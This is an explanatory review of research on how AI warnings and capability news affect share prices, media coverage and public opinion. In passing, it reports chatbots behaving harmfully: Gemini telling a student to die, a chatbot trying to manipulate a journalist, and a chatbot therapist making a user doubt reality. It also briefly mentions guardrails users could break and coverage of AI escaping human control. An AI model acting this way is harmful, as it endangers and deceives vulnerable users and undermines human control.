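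Gains for one group of companies can come with heavy losses for another. In early 2026 Anthropic promoted AI tools for updating programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on. Gong (2026) studied 31 companies around the time of this news in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*. Eight of them, including IBM and Accenture, earn money from maintaining or replacing old software. Another sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may rely on such software. The remaining seven are other technology companies, used as a benchmark.

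Over the three days centred on 24 February, the software-service companies lost 6.39% relative to the benchmark and the financial companies lost 2.61%. Almost all of these losses happened on 23 February, when the broadcaster CNBC covered the story. Measured from 24 February, the software-service companies lost only 0.92% and the financial companies gained 0.26%.

Gong calls the study exploratory. Bank shares fell, contrary to the expectation that cheaper upgrades would help banks. Comparing banks with technology companies can't rule out the effects of other news that affected only banks. Shares in the same industry also tend to fall together, so price data from eight companies on one day provide little more information than data from one.

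The February case still helps explain April, when security and software shares fell after Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In February Anthropic was promoting a useful service, and the companies whose work it threatened lost a similar amount. This makes it more likely that investors in April were reacting to the model's abilities and would have sold even without the warning.

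### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The effect of capability news on share prices depends heavily on the details, as two Chinese models show. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Both came close to the best American models of their time.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
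| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI developer | No data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for its o1-preview model and reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI developers might need far fewer chips than expected, and sold Nvidia shares. Kimi K3 cost about as much to run as some other leading models, so it gave investors less reason to doubt the demand for chips. It was worse news for Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had few other businesses. The share prices of Chinese companies with large businesses outside AI models, such as Alibaba and Tencent, fell little.

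Taboga treats these figures as descriptions and doesn't claim the models caused the falls. He didn't subtract the market's movement, and he chose the dates partly from commentary about when prices moved. Companies were reporting their earnings during both periods. In July 2026, investors were also selling chip shares for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

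Even so, a 17% fall in Nvidia is far larger than its usual price moves, and the news behind it was about cost. Impressive AI can lower AI share prices if it is also cheap. A critic who argues that a warning raises AI investment by making the technology sound powerful therefore needs to say which companies would profit from that power.

### Interest rates around model releases

Chow and colleagues argued that fear of extinction should raise interest rates. By the same reasoning, so should the prospect of great abundance, because people who expect to be rich also have less reason to save. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term American government bonds instead fell around the release of major AI models. In their model of the economy, this could mean that investors had come to think both "bliss" and "doom" less likely.

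Almost all the models in their sample were closed, meaning the developer kept the trained model to itself. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added models that anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. From fifteen trading days before each release to fifteen after, yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about the same amount for open ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

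If new models were steadily convincing investors that AI would transform the world or destroy it, yields should have risen around the releases of both open and closed models. Demonstrating AI's capabilities in a real product doesn't seem to have had that effect, which makes it less likely that a speech would. But it is hard to explain why yields moved in opposite directions around the two kinds of release, since open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect different people to profit from them. He also allows that companies may have released the two kinds at times when yields were moving for other reasons.

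### When AI fails

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) studied five American banks and financial companies that had incidents involving AI, a very small sample. The companies' average abnormal loss was 21.04%. Shares across the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days.

With only five companies, one very large loss can account for most of the average. Four losses of 5% and one of 85% would also average 21%. Journalists and researchers are also more likely to notice a failure if the share price crashes afterward, so the recorded losses are larger than typical ones. Durongkadej and colleagues found that companies with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower cash flow than others, so some may already have been in trouble.

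The small loss for the industry suggests that investors mostly blamed the companies involved and did not conclude that AI was dangerous for every bank. This fits Shen's explanation of why news about system failures might not affect average returns yet. Most failures so far have hurt one system or one company, and investors can protect themselves against those by owning shares in many companies. That wouldn't protect them against a failure that hit the whole economy.

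*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk when they bought the shares. If so, a company has a financial reason, unrelated to making AI sound powerful, to warn its shareholders.

### What companies tell their shareholders

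Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. By 2025, 72% of the companies in the S&P 500 named AI as such a risk, up from 12% in 2023. When most companies give the same warning, investors learn little from it about any one company.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared these warnings with later AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, used Anthropic's Claude models to sort both by type of risk, and checked samples against a human's classifications. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company's filings named the same type of risk, even without mentioning the incident.

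By this generous standard, companies disclosed about half. They did much better on some harms than on others.

| Kind of incident | Share disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| System failures, such as errors, unreliable performance and security flaws | 67% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 2% |
| All 1,901 incidents | 50% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already listed that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not list that type of risk in its filings before or after. The obvious difference is that Alphabet can lose money more easily by angering customers than by weakening the press in a foreign country.

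Companies have become better at naming risks. The share of incidents whose risks they did not disclose fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But they reported the incident itself in only 1.7% of cases, and in about another 1% they revised an existing warning to refer to the incident's details. Tesla revised a warning this way in 2022, naming its Full Self-Driving feature after a fatal crash.

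Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, reached a similar result with a smaller sample and a stricter standard. They searched the filings made in the year after each of 307 incidents at 21 companies. The filings specifically mentioned only four incidents, and referred to three more through a legal consequence, such as a regulator's action. They included general language about AI risk for 278 of the incidents, but that language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases.

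The exceptions mostly involved large sums of money or formal legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless-car business, Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose more harmful incidents, although seven disclosures are too few to rule this out.

None of this shows that companies broke the law, since a bad answer from a chatbot may be far too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. That is also a reason to think the average AI failure barely moves a large company's share price, and that the 21% loss is exceptional. But investors who rely on filings will see many statements that AI could go wrong and very few that it has gone wrong. This could make them less vigilant even if nobody told them that AI was overrated.

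### Capability, failure and policy news compared

| Kind of news | Study | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Borri and colleagues | Most exposed shares gain 0.9% to 1.7% on the least exposed over five days |
| Capability | Gong | Software-service companies lose 6.39% over three days |
| Capability | Taboga | Nvidia loses 17.0% after DeepSeek R1, before any adjustment |
| Failure | Durongkadej and colleagues | Five companies lose 21.04% on average, and their industry loses 0.13% |
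| Policy | Shen | Shares that follow the news earn about 0.5% a month more |
| Policy | Keil and colleagues | Mentioning rules such as the AI Act makes no significant difference |

Capability news has the best-documented effects, which include both rises and falls in share prices. Failure news lowers the share price of the company whose AI failed, but nobody has measured well by how much. The effect of policy news is the hardest to interpret. Shen's figure is an extra return that accumulates over months, so it can't be ranked against losses that occurred in a few days.

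Borri and colleagues' result gives a rough limit on how well a warning could advertise AI. Investors will rarely learn more about a model's abilities from a warning than from the model's release. If a release raises the most exposed shares by 1% or 2% relative to others, a warning that affected prices only by signalling capability should usually raise them by less. That effect would be too small to see on most days, and a signal that AI might be restricted could easily outweigh it. In September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown, chip shares fell about 5% more than the market's movement would explain.

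This limit applies to listed companies and to investors who already follow AI. It could be too low for a warning about a model that the public can't use, because the warning is then most of the information investors have about it.

### Private funding and the missing test

OpenAI and Anthropic were both private during the period these studies cover, so the studies contain almost no evidence on the companies whose warnings critics complain about most. A private company agrees on a share price with its investors perhaps once or twice a year, after weeks of negotiation, so researchers cannot compare its price the day before a warning with its price the day after.

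Taboga found a partial substitute in futures, sold on some cryptocurrency exchanges, that were tied to the expected value of the two companies' shares. Around the release of Kimi K3, Anthropic's futures fell 1.8% and OpenAI's fell 5.0%. Few people may trade these contracts, so their prices are unreliable. But cryptocurrency exchanges usually stay open at weekends. If the contracts were still trading in September, they would show how Anthropic's price moved on the Saturday when Amodei published his essay, before Monday's news about oil and interest rates.

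The more serious gap is that none of these studies separates a warning from the capability it reveals. A researcher who can't find matched pairs of announcements could score many model releases on two scales and fit an equation:

abnormal return = a + c × capability + w × warning

Here c is the effect of the model's capability, and w is the effect of warning about it. The charge that warnings are advertising is true only if w is above zero for the company giving the warning.

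This would take many more releases than the 47 on Björkegren's list of major releases from late 2022 to 2025. Suppose that half of the releases come with a warning, that the true effect of a warning is 1%, and that abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%. The researcher would need 144 releases for the effect to be two standard errors from zero. Companies also tend to warn most about their most capable models, which makes it harder to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of capability. If the correlation between warnings and capability were 0.8, she would need 400 releases.

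She could instead study warnings that come without a new model, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, since these are less mixed with news about capabilities. But an insider's alarm may lead investors to suspect that his company has something impressive it hasn't released, so even these warnings may signal capability.

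## Studies of how the news covers AI danger

The charge that warnings advertise AI assumes that the public hears a lot of them. Counts of news articles suggest that long-term risks and fears of extinction did not get much media attention, at least up to late 2024. In the largest recent sample with figures on this, only about 7% of the articles that reported any harm from AI mentioned an existential one. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, opens by saying the opposite, that much media attention has gone to these risks and fears since ChatGPT's release.

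### How a content analysis works

Figures like this come from content analysis. Researchers choose articles by a fixed rule and write questions about them, such as "Does the article mention human extinction?", with instructions for doubtful cases. Coders then answer the questions for each article.

How researchers choose articles can greatly change their results. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 news outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles. Many mentioned AI only in passing, and the search also picked up references to Air India. They kept the 8,924 articles that had AI among their three main topics. If they had kept all the articles, almost any kind of AI danger would have looked rarer.

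Researchers also need to know whether a second coder would give the same answers. The percentage of articles on which two coders agree is misleading, because they would sometimes agree even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 85% of articles, and each answers "no" 72% of the time. By chance, both would say "no" to 52% of articles (0.72 × 0.72) and "yes" to 8% (0.28 × 0.28), so they would agree on about 60%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Researchers often want at least 0.8 before relying on a result.

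Kappa can be low even when coders nearly always agree, if the subject is rare. If each coder marks 7% of articles as mentioning extinction, they would agree on 87% of articles by chance. Coders who agree on 90% would then have a kappa of only 0.23.

Large studies now use language models to categorize text. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had two people sort 1,060 descriptions of harm into categories. The two agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. OpenAI's GPT-4o did much worse, putting about 15% of the same descriptions in plainly wrong categories. The team kept only six broad categories, including existential risk, in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases the people had found. In some categories that met this threshold, more than a third of the cases it found didn't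 match the human answers.

These errors partly cancel out. If a model finds 70% of the real cases, and 65% of the cases it flags are real, a measured share of 7.2% corresponds to a true share of about 6.7%. The figures are accurate enough to show that a subject is rare, but not to rank two subjects that are one percentage point apart.

### Extinction and present harms

Allaham and colleagues collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Using GPT-4o, they found a negative effect of AI in 16,312 of them (38%). The first percentage column below gives the published results, and the second converts them into shares of the whole sample. One article can count in several rows.

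| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, toxic speech | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
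| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found that existential risk appeared in the news a seventh as often as societal risks. It concludes that existential risk was a small but "not entirely insignificant" part of the news, and that reporters cared more about tangible present risks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that coverage of extinction has pushed present harms out of the newspapers.

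But counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page 20, and stories about extinction may make the front page more often. The team could download only about a quarter of the articles it selected, often because of paywalls, so the sample probably underrepresents the financial newspapers that investors pay for. The sample also ends almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, when the share of articles about extinction was surely higher for a while.

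The same team looked at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The two studies' samples come from the same database and almost the same months, so the second does not independently confirm the first. It is more useful for showing how American coverage differs by political leaning. A fifth of the American articles about harm discussed the failures, limits or dangerous abilities of AI systems. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about systems that were not good enough, such as a chatbot with crude guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity or escaping human control. A coder would count both as news about AI safety, although the first kind of coverage portrays AI as weak and the second as extremely powerful.

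Piper and Pearman studied the tone of the news rather than the kind of danger. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini judge whether each article was negative and state the lesson a reader was meant to draw from it. In North American outlets, 33.1% of articles about AI were negative, more than double the share in outlets from China, India and the Middle East (12.8% to 14.7%). But the North American outlets were less negative about AI than about other subjects, where 40.8% of articles were negative.

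North American articles about AI also taught lessons of caution more often than articles elsewhere, by 15.1 percentage points. The gap fell to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for the gloomier tone of North American journalism in general. A cautious article about AI may therefore reflect the habits of American and Canadian journalism as much as its author's beliefs about AI.

Business coverage can be positive even where danger gets attention. In the North American news, articles that touched on semiconductors, finance or healthcare were generally more positive than those about politics or the media. *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026) reports that coders classed 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive and 32% as neutral. An investor who mostly reads business news may see fewer warnings than a voter who follows politics.

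### Who gets quoted

Complaints that the AI industry controls its own coverage predate ChatGPT. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, including running shoes and sex robots, or about announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times the share that relied on government sources and nearly twice the share for academics. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

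Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve. So in 2018 the press could promote AI through ordinary product news, without relying much on talk of extinction.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied the link between sources and tone more closely, using 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Benefits dominated 46% of them and costs dominated 37%. The balance depended heavily on whether the people quoted had a stake in the product discussed.

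| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

University researchers developing the product counted as having a stake, since they may want funding or believe in their work. The table doesn't prove that people with a stake made the articles positive. A journalist covering a launch will naturally call the developer, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call somebody else.

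The most common complaint, made in 53% of these articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five of the 208 mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to human existence. Disappointment was more common than grandiose promises, which usually took up one or two sentences and came from people in the industry.

Industry voices still dominated later coverage in the New York Times. Hanna Barakat found in *Selective Perspectives* that 67% of the people quoted in the newspaper's AI reporting worked in commercial technology and 6% in civil society organisations. The British percentage is of articles rather than people quoted, so comparing the two can't show whether industry's share has grown.

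A company doesn't seem to need warnings to get attention. The media-monitoring firm Carma studied 12,000 articles from 2025 and reported in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* that OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies, while Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious developer, received 4%. Among AI leaders, Altman received 33% of the coverage and Amodei 4%. This is presumably because far more people used ChatGPT. Anthropic's warnings may have won it more attention than a silent company of its size would have had, but they clearly didn't bring its coverage close to OpenAI's in 2025.

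### Close readings of the chatbot hype

Some scholars read texts for their meaning instead of counting them. In *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being*, Bareis examined company websites, public comments by 19 prominent men, and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He argues that companies and the press built the chatbot hype together out of four elements:

- They presented language models as if they were sources of knowledge.
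- They played up the uncanny and manipulative side of chatbots.
- They staged a contest between technology giants.
- They offered a choice between apocalypse and an almost religious promise of a better future.

Danger is part of both the second and fourth elements. A chatbot that tries to manipulate a journalist is alarming but also entertaining, and it seems to have a will of its own. Bareis thinks promoters can't create hype without reporters and users who pass the story on, and he calls this audience a "complicit collaborator".

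He defines hype as opportunistic exaggeration and says its promoters are more indifferent to the truth than deceitful. The texts can't settle this claim about motives. His list of prominent men includes Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who have warned of extinction. An article that quotes Hinton doesn't show what Hinton stood to gain.

In *Less hype, more drama* (University of Manchester), João Magalhães and Rik Smit came to a different view of some of the same coverage. They read the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023 and found that journalists had not systematically hyped AI. Reporters in all three countries compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but they also described struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens over what would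 happen next. The articles shared a sense that AI was coming whatever anyone did.

Magalhães thinks this sense of inevitability helped the big technology companies anyway, perhaps through the fear of being left behind that Calo described. If Magalhães is right, grim and cheerful articles could have the same effect on sales.

Other critics have applied the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to the extinction warnings. On this theory, an honest contribution to a debate must be true, sincere and appropriate to the norms of its setting, and a statement that fails one of these tests may be a strategic move disguised as an argument. The critics say the extinction argument fails the test of truth because it assumes a machine can be intelligent in the way people are, whereas they think intelligence depends on having a body and a life shared with others. They also expect the argument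 to draw attention and money away from the faults of existing systems.

The first objection is a position in the philosophy of mind. Many people who fear AI reject it or think it doesn't affect how much damage a system could do. The second is a prediction about attention and money, which nobody can confirm by analysing the argument.

Close readings are best at finding patterns that nobody had thought to put on a coder's list, such as inevitability. They can show that a story exists and how its parts fit together. Bareis's examples show that doom and salvation appear side by side in talk about chatbots, but not how often, because he chose speakers for their prominence and a reader looking for hype will find the articles that contain it.

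### Attention to present harms after spring 2023

In the months after the pause letter and the extinction statement, many researchers and campaigners complained that talk of extinction was distracting people from present harms. Nick Clegg, a senior executive at Meta, made a similar complaint, so it did not come only from the industry's critics.

In late 2023, one writer tested whether interest in existential risk from AI affects interest in its present harms, using data on web searches, social media followers, grants and policy. The writer worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. The main test used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. The writer assumed that interest in a present harm depends on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other unknown influences that are independent of each other. The effects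 and changes below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |
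| Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |

Most of the effects are small, and some are positive while others are negative. The estimates for copyright and AI ethics are negative, consistent with the distraction argument, yet searches for both rose more than searches for the other topics. They might have risen even further without the talk of extinction, but it is at least as likely that the model is too simple, because a single event such as the release of GPT-4 can affect searches for several topics at once.

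The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so its yearly support roughly quadrupled. Its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Critics who raise AI ethics problems, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

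The evidence on policy was more mixed. President Biden's order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. But at the British AI summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

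Together, these data make it unlikely that the warnings of 2023 caused a collapse in attention or funding for present harms. They can't rule out a smaller loss, because nobody knows how large the grants would have been without the warnings, and foundations often take months to change their priorities. No one seems to have repeated the analysis with later data, although experimenters have since tested the distraction claim directly. Swoboda and colleagues go further and argue that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating AI now, but they don't measure what effect it has had.

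### Danger and capability in the same coverage

News coverage of AI's dangers and of its capabilities seems to have risen together over the long run. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times articles, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. A thesis on American news between 2018 and 2024 similarly found that the tone became slightly more negative while talk about the future focused more on opportunities. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barakat complained that news stories both exaggerate AI's advantages and dramatise its risks.

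Much of this could come from the growing number of articles about AI. Vicsek and colleagues found very few in their three newspapers before 2016, a peak in 2019, a dip, and then a surge in 2023. If a newspaper publishes ten times as many articles about AI and nothing else changes, it will publish ten times as many about extinction and about impressive new abilities. The growing share of Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk in Shen's study probably reflects this growth too.

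A better test would be whether articles that mention extinction make AI sound more capable than other articles do. The studies with the largest samples didn't measure both. The closest evidence is from Vicsek and colleagues, who found that the Washington Post had more sentences with spectacular promises, and more about extreme harm, than the other two newspapers, but these were a handful of sentences in 48 articles.

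Anthis and colleagues analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.4 million Twitter posts, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found separate debates about whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and about whether to speed up or slow down its development. This suggests that a person's view on one question need not determine their view on the other. For example, someone who sees AI as a mere tool may still want to slow it down because companies use it to spy on workers.

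Even a perfect count of articles would show what newspapers published but not how readers reacted. People choose newspapers that suit them, skip stories, and argue with what they read. Coders record the same "yes" for an article about extinction whether a reader concludes that AI must be extremely powerful, decides that the newspaper is exaggerating again, or stops at the headline.

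## Experiments in which people read warnings

Anxious people may seek out warnings about AI, so a poll in which readers of warnings are more worried can't show that the warnings caused the worry. If an experimenter randomly chooses who reads a warning, those who read it and those who don't will include about equal numbers of anxious people, and likewise of people who use AI every day or distrust newspapers.

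The groups will still differ somewhat by chance. If answers on a scale from 1 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5 and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.11, so a difference of 0.2 could easily arise by chance.

Studies that question the same people before and after a warning, with no comparison group, provide much weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70% after a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard. But people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are unusual, and those who disliked it may have skipped the second questionnaire. In the pilot for *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks had made them more concerned,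 though some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

Randomized experiments have limits too. Participants usually read one text and answer questions minutes later, whereas the public has heard warnings for years. By 2024 hardly anyone in a control group could have been unfamiliar with the idea that AI is dangerous, so these experiments measure the effect of one more warning. Researchers also make participants pay attention, which newspapers can't do with their readers. Most of the outcomes measured are opinions or intentions, and none of these experiments used a sample of investors.

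### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

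Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines about existential risk, each with the opening lines of its article. Others saw five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated statements about harms from AI. For each one, they rated whether AI could cause the harm ("capability"), how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table compares people who read about existential risk with people who read nothing.

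| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
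| Present harms would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects existed, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average, so the two researchers adjusted the P values upwards.

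The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. A change of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall, and six of the seven estimated effects on it are positive. People still thought AI much more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in how much present harms would matter, which just missed significance after the adjustment. The third experiment was larger, and its participants answered questions about every harm on the list instead of one chosen at random. It found a small rise, and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. So the fall in the second experiment was probably due to chance or to the way the question was asked.

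This is good evidence against one version of the distraction charge, that readers who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about deepfakes. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was a little more cautious than the title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

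Another version of the argument is that dangers compete for limited attention, and the experiment provides less evidence about this. Participants can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend the same afternoon on biased hiring software, and a foundation can give each dollar only once. A survey of the public can't settle whether an event like the 2023 British summit, which emphasized existential risk, drew attention away from other dangers. The extinction headlines in the experiment also didn't displace any other news, but on a newspaper's front page they may displace a story about a wrongful arrest.

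### Messages that people say would make them act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short warnings about AI on 1,063 American adults in October 2025, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random. The person picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

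score = (times picked as most − times picked as least) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked a message as most persuasive 1,000 times and as least persuasive 700 times, it would score about +0.09. Forced choice has an advantage over ordinary ratings because respondents can't call everything important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Much of the low score for mental health comes from one badly received message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the mental health theme averages zero.

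The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test shows which of the 18 messages people prefer, but it had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether any of them makes people more likely to act. The top message could still have put people off acting, and the extinction messages, which came last, could still have worked. Nobody in the test had to sign anything. In related focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the winning theme may produce more worry than action.

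Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI's risks; the campaign agency Blue State; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. By their own account, warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail. But the result suits their recommended strategy of building support around everyday harms and turning it into laws that also guard against catastrophe. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to imagine exponential growth, but concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that either tendency applies to AI.

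Newer work for campaigners suggests that their messages can still mention extinction. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious had conservative and liberal focus groups turn dials to show their reactions to messages about AI. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the narrative that worked with everyone began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to different orders, so another order might have worked just as well.

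### Whether a warning makes AI seem more capable

The charge that warnings advertise AI depends on whether they convince readers that AI is powerful in a way worth paying for. The closest published test is Hoes and Gilardi's capability question, but it isn't very close. They asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, which combines whether AI could do it with whether it will. Someone can also become more convinced that AI might end civilisation without expecting it to be more useful for everyday tasks such as working on a spreadsheet.

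Their second experiment also measured how powerful people thought AI was, and two of the experiments included outcomes related to support for regulation, including a petition. The main article doesn't report these results. The data are public, so another researcher could check whether extinction headlines raised the perceived power of AI.

A forecast that AI will soon replace workers makes AI sound more capable than most warnings do. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested such forecasts on 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts cited experts who expected AI to replace people in jobs from software engineering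 to nursing.

The forecasts had little effect on when people expected automation to arrive. Together they raised worry about unemployment, but a nearer date didn't raise it more than a distant one. Only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect on its own, perhaps because people found it easier to believe. The survey took place in March 2024, when the earliest date was less than three years away.

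This weakens the idea that alarming claims about AI reliably impress the public, because a forecast people don't believe can't make the product seem much better. An investor with a technical adviser might react differently, as might a member of the public who had read about the Hugging Face attack.

### Willingness to use and buy AI

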